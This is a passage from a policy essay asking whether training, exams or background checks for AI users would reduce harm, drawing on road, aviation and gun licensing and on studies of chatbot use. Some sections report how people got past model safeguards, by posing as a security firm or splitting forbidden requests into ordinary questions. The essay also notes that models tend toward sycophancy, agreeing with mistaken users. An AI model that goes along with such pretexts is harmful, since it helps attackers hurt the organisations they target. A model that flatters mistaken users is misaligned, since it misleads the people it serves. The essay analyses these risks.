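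The rise at 18 has two plausible explanations. Some teenagers may wait until 18 to avoid the restrictions, then start driving alone with little practice. Others may go through the scheme but gain less experience of difficult conditions, so they make some beginner's mistakes later. If either explanation is right, the scheme only delays some of the deaths it appears to prevent at 16. The study was observational and can't confirm either one, but a government that evaluated its scheme only on 16-year-olds would overstate how many lives it had saved.

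### Northern Ireland's new scheme

Northern Ireland introduced graduated licensing on 1 October 2026. Drivers aged 17 to 23 hold 8% of licences there but account for 24% of fatal or serious collisions, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Graduated Driver Licensing*. New learners must now wait at least six months before taking the practical test. They must also pass the theory test and complete a training programme, which they record in a £17 app.

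After the test, new drivers must display an "R" plate for two years. For the first six months, those under 24 may carry only one passenger aged 14 to 20 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. The limit doesn't cover immediate family, and it doesn't apply if someone aged 21 or over who has held a full licence for three years sits in front. Breaking this rule risks a £1,000 fine and three penalty points, and a new driver who gets six points within two years loses their licence.

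This is a mild version of graduated licensing, since a new driver may still drive alone at any hour. Northern Ireland is also removing the rule that new drivers must stay below 45 miles an hour for a year, so under the new scheme they may drive at the normal speed limit.

The department cites TRL research that such schemes reduce young drivers' collisions by 5% to 40%, depending on how strong they are. It's too early to say where Northern Ireland will fall in that range, because few people will complete the new learning period before April 2027. A new practical test, with satnav directions and about 20 minutes of independent driving, starts on 1 April. With so many changes at once, it will be difficult to tell whether the waiting period, the training, the passenger limit or the test caused any fall in crashes. The British trial suggests the new test is the least likely of these to make a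 measurable difference.

### Testing older drivers again

The risk of a crash rises again in old age, so some countries retest older drivers. In 2006 Denmark introduced a short test of memory and other mental abilities for people renewing their licences at 70 or over. Anu Siren and Annette Meng compared deaths before and after the change in *Cognitive screening of older drivers does not produce safety benefits* (2012). The number of older drivers in fatal crashes did not change significantly. But more older people were killed while walking or cycling, with no similar rise among younger people.

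Siren and Meng thought that some older people had probably given up driving and started to walk or cycle instead, which is more dangerous for them than travelling by car. They couldn't confirm this because they used national figures and didn't follow individuals. Denmark is also a small country with few fatal crashes, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Still, the study shows why counting crashes by licensed drivers isn't enough to judge a test. People who stop driving because of the test can end up less safe if what they do instead is riskier.

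### A restricted first stage for AI users

Graduated licensing has the best record of these measures, but only part of it would carry over to AI. Some of its benefit comes from making teenagers wait until they are more mature, and that delay wouldn't help a 45-year-old bookkeeper who has never used an AI agent. But limits on what she may do with the agent would reduce the damage from her early mistakes.

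Suppose her firm lets the agent read its invoices and prepare payments, but a colleague who knows the system must approve each of the first 50. After that, she may approve payments of up to £500 to existing suppliers alone. She gets wider powers only once a check of her work shows that she catches the agent's errors. The spending limits that Estonia plans for AI agents could enforce part of this scheme, and neither the firm nor the state would need to hold a written exam.

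Deciding which uses of AI to restrict is difficult. Safety researchers identified night driving and young passengers as risks from decades of crash records. Plausible equivalents for AI are irreversible actions, work with other people's money or private data, and tasks that run unattended for hours. These are informed guesses, because nobody has comparable records linking AI accidents to the user's experience. A company that hosts models could start collecting them, for example by recording how often new and experienced users have to reverse an agent's actions.

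AI users often don't notice their mistakes, so six months of waiting would achieve little by itself. A first stage for AI users would need someone to check their work and tell them what they missed, which an employer can arrange much more easily than a private person can. At home, the closest substitute is an agent that asks for confirmation before it spends money or deletes anything. This is a product feature rather than a licence condition, and the requests could annoy users so much that they approve everything without reading it.

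Drivers go through their first 3,000 miles only once, but AI users often have to adjust to new models. Even experienced users may trust a new model too much because the previous one behaved differently. It may make more sense to apply the tightest limits to everyone in the first weeks after a model's release than to reserve them for people who are new to AI.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Northern Ireland exempts carers from the six-month wait because a vulnerable person may depend on their driving. A disabled person who relies on an AI agent to fill in forms would have a similar claim to an exemption. The Danish study gives reason to worry about what people would do instead. Someone shut out of a well-protected model might turn to a less protected one, or make the decision without help.

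The evidence on tests offers less guidance. The British hazard test gives some support to an AI exam based on planted mistakes, but a trial would still have to show that people who pass go on to cause less harm. The Delhi experiment suggests that an issuer could more easily prove later that it had checked a candidate's passport than that it had tested the candidate's skill, especially if candidates took the exam at home.

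The DeKalb results are also a reason for caution about courses. The pupils learned to drive better, but they also started driving sooner, and an AI course might likewise encourage people to hand over work they would otherwise have done themselves. Some places have let young drivers leave the restricted stage early if they took a driving course, and crash rates rose. Letting people run AI agents unattended after a few hours of online lessons could be the same mistake.

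## Would training and testing make AI users safer?

A course or an exam can prevent only the harm that people cause by using AI badly. No authority counts these accidents as police count road crashes, so the evidence on how common they are comes from experiments and the few places where mistakes leave a public record, such as the courts.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios that doctors had written, such as that of a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, for instance see a GP or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which for most people was a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's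 *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure, and may have done worse at naming conditions. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people who used search engines named the right condition more than 40% of the time, and Mahdi considers the difference between them and the chatbot users statistically meaningful.

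A patient's safety depends more on choosing the right next step than on naming the condition, where the gap was 60 points. The models alone chose the right step only 56.3% of the time, so someone who gave them every detail and followed their advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly in more than four cases out of ten. Perfect training in how to question the models would therefore have raised users' scores on this measure by only about 12 points, unless it also taught them when to overrule the models.

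The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. People often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Many replies mixed good and bad advice, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that users struggled to tell the good from the bad. Some people ignored a correct diagnosis. In one scenario, the patient was bleeding around the brain. One participant told GPT-4o that he had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and it correctly advised him to get medical help at once. Another described a "terrible headache", and the model suggested resting in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

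A course could teach people to describe all their symptoms at once, but it could hardly teach them the medical knowledge to recognise which details matter, such as the suddenness of a headache. People who have that knowledge need the chatbot less. Doctors ask patients for these details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper proposes testing whether models ask the key questions before they answer, which would make their developers responsible for getting the details.

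Google has tried something similar on its Health app. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an assistant that leads people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. The experiment was offered to 5,960 American adults. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about as safe. Users of the structured versions more often felt prepared, but they were surveyed right after the conversation, so the survey didn't measure whether their appointments went better. The researchers got these results by changing the assistant, without training users.

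The Oxford trial is also limited as a measure of harm. Nobody in it was ill, and people may describe their own symptoms better than those of a character they read about. The three models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. The people with chatbots chose the right action about as often as the control group, so the trial doesn't show that untrained users were in more danger than people without AI. They mostly missed out on help the models could have given.

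### Invented citations

Lawyers who file AI-invented cases are better documented, because judges write about them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of these decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 cases in late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it omits mistakes that no judge noticed.

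The number of new cases has fallen throughout 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. He adds cases as he learns of them, so the recent figures may rise. He told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered", and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. The threat of fines may have helped too. A general exam for AI users can't explain the fall, because none existed in those months.

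Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. That doesn't prove that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. The lawyers in the database had already spent years earning a licence, but their exams covered law, not AI, so their errors don't show that an AI exam would fail to prevent such mistakes. The errors do suggest that ignorance is only part of the problem, since every lawyer knows how to look up a case.

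A recent case in Delaware is harder for supporters of training to explain. A lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee signed and filed a brief containing quotations that no court had written, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review anything AI produced, and more than 200 employees had completed its training in AI ethics. The lawyer used an AI search tool to help draft and condense his arguments, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not check them himself before filing.

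The day after the other side pointed this out, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge wrote that lawyers can't meet their duty to check by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program (Will, 2026). She later ordered him to pay $2,500. She didn't order him to take an AI ethics course, because he had already taken several and led training at the firm. He would almost certainly have passed a written exam on the risks of AI, though we can't tell from one case how many errors the firm's training prevented.

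Scientists make the same mistake. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that authors had cited at least 146,932 non-existent works in 2025 alone. The problem was worse among small teams and authors early in their careers, who may know less about their field or have fewer colleagues to read the reference list. If the cause is a lack of colleagues, having someone else check the references would help more than a training course.

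Invented citations are easy to count because anyone can check whether the source exists. They mostly waste time and money. No database counts the subtler errors Hicks warns of, such as an argument that quietly hurts the client. Those errors could become relatively more common as models stop making up cases.

### Trials of training

An early trial of AI training found that a little training could make people less accurate. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group and set some of them a business problem designed to be beyond the model's ability. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for those with GPT-4 and about 60% for those who also received a short overview of how to prompt it. The overview may have encouraged people to rely on the model when they should have doubted it. OpenAI has since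 replaced GPT-4, and teaching people to prompt a model is different from teaching them to check its answers. Still, the result resembles what happened in DeKalb County, where driving lessons led teenagers to start driving sooner.

Longer courses have mostly been tried on doctors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at LUMS, a university in Pakistan, ran two trials with doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in recognising when a model is wrong. In the earlier trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4o scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But the doctors beat the model in 31% of cases, which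 according to LUMS involved warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed.

The earlier trial shows that GPT-4o helped trained doctors, but not whether the training helped, because every doctor in both groups had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have gained just as much from the model, or they might have trusted it when it was wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the other trial, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions if they wanted. The team left the suggestions unaltered for half the doctors and planted errors in three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

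| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, half of which had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. Bad advice still misled the doctors after twenty hours of training. This study also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the loss a lot or not at all.

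*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the common advice to ask AI for sources. With help from a model, 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor's own answer differed from the model's and the model was right, doctors adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the model was wrong, a supporting citation cut the share of doctors who kept their own correct answer from 92% to 35%.

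The doctors rated whether each source supported the answer, so they weren't careless about the citations. But a real source can appear to support a wrong conclusion. Wrong answers with a plausible source may also be harder to spot for other reasons, so the citation may not explain the whole drop. Still, a course that taught people to trust any answer with a real reference would leave them vulnerable to these errors.

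Training users can also change what a model says. Models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users who are mistaken. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after a lesson in prompting, which for some focused on sycophancy. After the lesson, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice. Some of the users' errors still got into the conversation and then into the advice, and the researchers concluded that literacy and prompting alone "may be insufficient". A maker could get the same improvement by training the model to disagree more.

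### Knowing about AI and using it well

People who learn about AI may come to feel more competent than they are. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The study doesn't show that knowledge caused the overconfidence, since confident people may be the ones who learn about AI. Newer models have also replaced the version of ChatGPT used in the study.

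The case for a universal test starts from the premise that some users can't recognise their own ignorance. If Fernandes and colleagues are right, an exam on how models work could pass many of the people it is meant to screen out.

Questionnaires are no better, because they measure what people believe about themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults who had played the part of a model in training rated their own AI literacy at an average of 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 in a control group. That is a fair-sized difference of a little over half a standard deviation. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared such beliefs with behaviour. After a workshop, students worked differently with a model on a science task, but their self-ratings barely changed, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the workshop's effect. The ratings also didn't predict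 how well the students did.

### What would the exam be about?

An exam is valid if it measures the skill it is meant to measure, but for a general-purpose model it is hard even to say what that skill is. *Generative AI Literacy* (Annapureddy, Fornaroli and Gatica-Perez, 2024) searched five databases in December 2023 and found only six papers on the subject and no established definition. It proposed twelve competencies, from basic knowledge of AI to prompting, programming, ethics and law. Many people could use a chatbot safely for years without learning to program, while the Delaware lawyer probably had most of the relevant knowledge and lacked only the habit of opening the cases.

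The syllabus would also go out of date quickly. In 2023, a sensible course would have taught lawyers that chatbots make up cases. A lawyer who learned only that might now stop checking once he had confirmed that a case exists, even though the quotation from it could still be false.

Models can also answer the test questions. The chatbots in the Oxford trial belonged to a class of models that score well on medical licensing exams, which are harder than any written test on AI safety would be. In Times Higher Education in 2023, Andrew West compared students who use AI in their assessments to learners who take a driving test in a self-driving car, and argued that a licence earned that way wouldn't show that the holder could drive.

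West's comparison works for an essay that students are supposed to write themselves. An AI licence is different because candidates will go on using AI, and the test is of how well they supervise it. The examiner has to let the candidate use one model while blocking any other that could check its answers for them. Luckin (2026), in *Assessing What Matters*, argues that exams in general should test recall less and judgement and self-awareness more. For AI users, that would mean watching what they do with a model's answer.

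Outside the exam room, though, people may use a second tool to check the first. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records. If software catches nearly all invented citations, there will soon be little point in testing whether people can spot them. An exam would do better to focus on mistakes that software can't catch because only the user has the information needed to spot them.

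### A test with planted errors

A test that borrowed its method from Qazi's trial might meet these objections. Suppose an accountant sits in a supervised room for two hours with a file of invoices, contracts and emails. A model has already used the file to prepare payments and a report, and the examiner has planted 20 errors in them. Some are wrong figures. Others are failures to account for something in the emails, or payments to suppliers without the approval that the contract requires. The accountant may use the file and ordinary reference works, and must mark the errors and say what she would do about them.

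The score has to count false alarms as well as errors caught, because someone who marks every payment as suspect would find all 20 errors but be of no use to an employer. Examiners could also include a task that should never be given to the model, to see whether the candidate refuses to delegate it.

A ten-minute quiz couldn't reliably separate careful users from careless ones, because a test needs many planted errors to do that. Suppose a careful user has a 90% chance of catching each error, a careless user has a 60% chance, and the pass mark is 80%. With five errors, the careful user would find the required four 92% of the time and the careless user 34% of the time. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 16, the careful user would pass 96% of the time and the careless user 5%. These figures assume that the errors are equally hard to spot and that missing one doesn't affect the chance of catching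 the next.

Examiners could keep the exam format and replace the errors each time a new model came out, using mistakes that the model's users had missed. This would be easier than rewriting a syllabus, but a certificate from last year would still show only that its holder caught the mistakes in that year's exam.

The test would also need a different version for each kind of work, because checking invoices would show little about how well a radiologist uses AI. This is manageable in a profession with its own examiners, and medical schools have started to try something similar. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application that combined a chatbot with diagnostic exercises. A test for the general public would have to use everyday tasks, and someone who can spot an AI's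 mistake in a holiday booking may still trust it when it gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

The largest weakness of any such exam is that candidates know it contains errors. At work, a model may be right hundreds of times in a row, and people who find nothing wrong for weeks tend to stop looking. Airports deal with this by using software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, so screeners never know when a test is coming. An employer could likewise plant occasional errors in an AI agent's output, as long as a safeguard removed any the employee missed before they did damage. This would measure everyday care, which an exam can't, and would keep up with each new model. It wouldn't work for people using AI at home, because they have nobody to plant the errors.

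### What the test would have to prove

The designers of such a test would need to show that it gives consistent results before anyone made it compulsory. The same candidate should get much the same score on two papers with different errors, marked by different people. The British road test did surprisingly badly when researchers checked its consistency in the 1990s.

The designers would then have to show that the score predicts how well people catch mistakes at work. They could test several thousand employees, keep the results secret from their managers, and count how many of the model's mistakes each person let through over the following year. If high scorers did not let through fewer mistakes than low scorers, the exam would be measuring something else, perhaps how well people perform when they expect to be tricked.

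Only a randomised trial could show that requiring the test reduces harm. Researchers would randomly assign some workers to pass the test before getting access to an AI agent, and give the others access straight away. They would have to count serious errors among everyone assigned to each group, including people who failed or gave up, and record how much work each group handed to the agent. Otherwise, a test that made people overconfident and led them to delegate twice as much could look like a success because errors per task had fallen.

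Such a trial would have to be far larger than those run so far. If 5% of untested workers let through a serious error in a year, and the test cut that to 4%, researchers would need nearly 7,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Qazi's trials had 58 and 44 doctors in total. Smaller trials could detect a larger effect or count minor errors, which are more common, but a fall in minor errors would be weaker evidence of a fall in serious ones.

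The makers would probably replace the model during the year, and researchers could compare the two groups before and after the change. If the tested workers were better only with the model they had been tested on, a licence would have to expire with each new release.

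## Does the worst harm come from careless users or malicious ones?

A trial of that kind measures the mistakes of workers who are trying to do their jobs properly. A course on getting good results from a model could also make malicious users better at causing harm. A government therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about careless users or malicious ones before it chooses a licence.

An exam can help prevent careless harm by screening out people who miss errors, such as a bookkeeper who doesn't notice that her AI agent has paid the wrong supplier. But a thief who wants the agent to pay him will fail the exam only if he is clumsy. Suppose 100 million people take a test that 80% of them pass, and 100 of them are attackers who pass at the same rate. The test would exclude 20 attackers and about 20 million other people, and the 80 attackers who pass would be the more skilful ones.

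"Worst" can mean the largest total or the largest single event. The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year. Carelessness accounts for nearly all of them, though a malicious driver can kill dozens of people. The deadliest aviation accident, a runway collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, while the attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000.

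People who fear malicious AI users mostly worry about a single catastrophic event. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that the spread of "capable AI hackers and virologists" would make it easier for terrorists to cause a catastrophe. They want governments to track advanced chips and protect models from theft, and AI companies to detect and prevent malicious use, but none of these measures involves testing users' skill.

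### Qualified pilots who meant harm

The four September 11 hijackers who flew the planes all held FAA pilot certificates. Mohamed Atta and Marwan al-Shehhi earned commercial certificates in December 2000 after training in Florida, and Hani Hanjour had held one since 1999. When Hanjour practised on an airliner simulator in Arizona in 2001, an instructor found his work well below standard and advised him to stop, according to the 9/11 Commission. He finished the initial course anyway. A stricter flight test might have delayed him, but it would not have revealed why he wanted to fly.

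After the attacks, Congress left the flight test much as it was. The government took over passenger screening from private contractors, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors, and foreign citizens had to pass a security check before an American flight school could train them. The FAA also gained the power to revoke the certificate of anyone security officials consider a threat. Most of these measures keep dangerous people away from aircraft or flight training, and none depends on how well a person flies.

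One of these measures, the reinforced cockpit door, later helped a pilot kill his passengers. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. He killed himself and the other 149 people on board. French investigators found that his instructors and examiners had rated his flying above standard.

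Lubitz's medical history gave more warning than his flying did. He had suffered from severe depression during his training, and his medical certificate carried a note that it would lapse if the illness returned. In the weeks before the crash he saw several doctors, one of whom recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. None of them told the aviation authority or the airline. German law protected patients' confidentiality, and Lubitz had hidden his illness from his employer. The investigators asked for clearer rules on when a doctor may warn the authorities. They also recommended support for pilots who fear losing their income, since that fear gives them a strong reason to hide an illness.

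Within days of the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. It later let airlines decide, and German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. Since 2021, EU rules have required airlines to arrange a psychological assessment of pilots before they start work and to give them access to a support programme. The rules also provide for random alcohol tests by inspectors. An assessment at hiring can still miss an illness that begins or returns years later.

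### Background checks on gun buyers

Gun licences are a closer model for screening malicious users, because nearly all gun deaths are deliberate. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* reports 48,830 gun deaths in the United States in 2021, of which 53.9% were suicides and 42.9% homicides. All other causes, including accidents, made up about 3%. Federal law requires licensed dealers to submit each buyer's application for an FBI background check, which normally takes minutes. If the FBI hasn't finished after three business days, the sale can go ahead. Federal law doesn't require a check for sales between private individuals, though 21 states and the District of Columbia require one for most private handgun sales.

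Some states also have permit-to-purchase laws, which require buyers to get a permit first. The buyer applies directly to a public authority, such as the local police, which vets the application and starts a background check (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022, *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*). Missouri had such a law for 86 years and gave this job to local sheriffs, according to Vital City's *State Gun Laws Matter*. Handgun sales rose quickly after the state repealed the law in 2007.

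Connecticut, by contrast, introduced permits in 1995. To estimate the effect, researchers constructed an imaginary Connecticut from a weighted average of other states, chosen so that its gun homicide rate closely matched the real state's before 1995. They then compared the two after the law took effect. If the imaginary state had five gun homicides per 100,000 people and the real one had three, they would credit the law with a 40% reduction.

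An early study, with data to 2005, estimated that Connecticut's permit law had reduced gun homicides by 40%. A later study, with data to 2017, put the reduction at 28% and estimated that Missouri's repeal of its permit law had raised gun homicides by 47%. Degli Esposti and colleagues consider the evidence for permits compelling, but they note that it comes from only these two states. Other changes in Connecticut or Missouri at the same time, such as in policing, could account for part of the difference.

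A broader study, *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024), compared 48 states between 1976 and 2022 and found a smaller difference. Laws that required a permit for every gun purchase were associated with an 18.3% lower gun homicide rate, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 32%. Permits had no clear association with killings by other means, so a general fall in violence is a less likely explanation. But only seven states had such laws, and in about half of them gun homicide had already been changing at a somewhat different rate from elsewhere.

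Siegel found no reduction in states that checked every buyer at the point of sale, including those buying from private sellers, but required no permit. He suggests two reasons: permit applicants usually have to appear in person at a law enforcement agency, and the agency also searches state records, which are better than the federal database at revealing lesser offences such as stalking and domestic violence. An AI company's check of an uploaded passport is closer to the quick point-of-sale check than to the permit process.

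The research organisation RAND spent ten years reviewing studies of American gun laws. The last edition of its review covers 207 studies, and RAND (2026) reports "increased confidence" that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. It grades evidence as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, gives the current grades:

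| Law | Outcome | RAND's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks by licensed dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks extended to private sales | Fewer homicides in total | Moderate |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer gun homicides and fewer homicides in total | Limited |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer or less deadly mass shootings | Limited |

These grades reflect how much good research supports an effect, so a large effect can get a low grade if few studies have measured it. Permits get a lower grade than dealer checks partly because so few states have them. But RAND and Siegel do seem to disagree about private sales.

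The evidence for training gun owners is weaker. Napoletano's summary of RAND's 2026 edition lists no training law among those with a measured benefit. *Deregulation of public civilian gun carrying and violent crimes*, which covers 1981 to 2019, does estimate that gun assaults rose by 32% in states that stopped requiring live-fire training for people who carry concealed guns. But those states had stopped requiring carrying permits altogether, so the increase may have little to do with what the training taught.

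Gun checks have two advantages that an AI check would lack. Many people who shoot somebody are already known to the police for violence, whereas a first-time attacker with a laptop may have no record. A permit also takes time to get, which matters because many killings and suicides are impulsive. According to Napoletano, RAND finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. A week's delay would do little to stop somebody who has planned an attack for months.

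### How much AI helps beginners and experts

Many would-be attackers have lacked the skill to carry out their plans. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, repeatedly tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and isn't known to have hurt anyone with them, though it later killed people with nerve gas. If AI can supply the missing skill, malicious users become more dangerous. Researchers measure this as uplift, the difference between what people achieve with AI and without it.

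The largest public trial in a real laboratory found that AI models helped beginners only a little. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks representing skills with both medical and harmful uses. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

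Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, but the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Beginners gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, 47 of whom had a background in science or engineering. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert results. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty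 getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The two trials' results are compatible, because answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the experts worked without AI and had at most 30 minutes for each question, so the results don't show how much an expert would gain from a model.

There is much less evidence on experts. In an experiment published in January 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but either increase could have been due to chance. GPT-4 is now far out of date, and the models in the two 2026 papers are at least a year old. Developers have since released much stronger models than these, so the trials probably understate what people could achieve with today's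 models if they got round the safeguards.

Experts may be able to do great harm without help. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had passed his employer's vetting and could have passed any biosafety exam. Wybitul suggests accepting official biosafety certificates from people who want answers to the riskiest biology questions. Ivins would have passed that check, though it would exclude most outsiders.

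A compulsory AI course could even increase the danger from outsiders. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored the beginners who used them, which suggests that the beginners weren't using the models as well as they could have. Teaching people to describe a problem fully and to check one model against another could narrow that gap, whatever their purpose. Hong and colleagues' results make this less certain, at least for laboratory work. Everyone in that trial had four hours of training in using AI, but in the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed.

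### Who gets caught misusing AI

Reports from governments and AI companies describe malicious users at every level of skill. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in January 2024 that all types of attacker, from states to unskilled criminals, were already using AI to some degree. It expected AI to make hacking easier for novices, while the most sophisticated uses would still require expertise and resources. Google reported a year later that government-backed groups used its Gemini model mainly to speed up familiar work such as research, translation and fixing code. Iranian groups used it most.

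In August 2025 Anthropic described criminals who relied on AI for skills they didn't have. One person who seemed unable to write complex malware without help used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies. Another criminal used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money to keep the data private.

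In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a far more capable attacker, which it identified as a group backed by the Chinese state, had tried to break into about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by telling it that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. A competence test would not have stopped them. AI companies now require some applicants to prove that their firm exists and has its client's permission, which would at least have forced the hackers to forge evidence or steal somebody's identity.

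These reports don't show whether carelessness or malice does more harm in total. The companies search their records for attackers, so their reports won't include a son who gives his mother the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. They also see only their own services, so they have no record of an attacker who runs an open-weight model at home. The documented cases suggest that a single malicious user can hurt many more people than a lawyer who files an invented citation. But there are probably far more careless users, and their mistakes could become more serious as they give AI agents more control over money and computer systems.

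### Screening 100 million people

Even an accurate test for malicious intent works badly when very few applicants are malicious. Suppose 100 million people apply for a licence to use AI, and 100 of them are malicious. A background check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would stop 90 malicious people and refuse about a million innocent ones, so only about one in 11,000 of the people refused would be malicious.

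Now suppose people must pass the same check only to use a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and 100,000 people apply. The outcome depends on how many of the 100 attackers apply. The table shows what happens if all of them do, and if having to identify themselves deters 90 of them.

| | Licence for all AI | Dangerous capability, all 100 attackers apply | Dangerous capability, 10 attackers apply |
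|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Attackers refused | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Attackers approved | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Innocent people refused | About 1 million | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Innocent people refused for each attacker refused | About 11,000 | 11 | 111 |

The narrow scheme refuses about a thousandth as many innocent people, and they lose less because they can still use AI for everything else. It also makes reviewing refusals practical. At an hour each, one person could review roughly 1,100 refusals in about seven months, while a million would take 500 people a year. Ten approved attackers out of 100 may still be too many if one of them could cause a catastrophe, so a provider would have to keep monitoring the people it had approved.

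The comparison assumes that a provider can separate the dangerous capability from everything else. Wybitul points out that an attacker can break a forbidden request into ordinary-looking questions that a model will answer. A provider may therefore have to require the check for many innocent questions too. Most people might still be unaffected, since Wybitul estimates that a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

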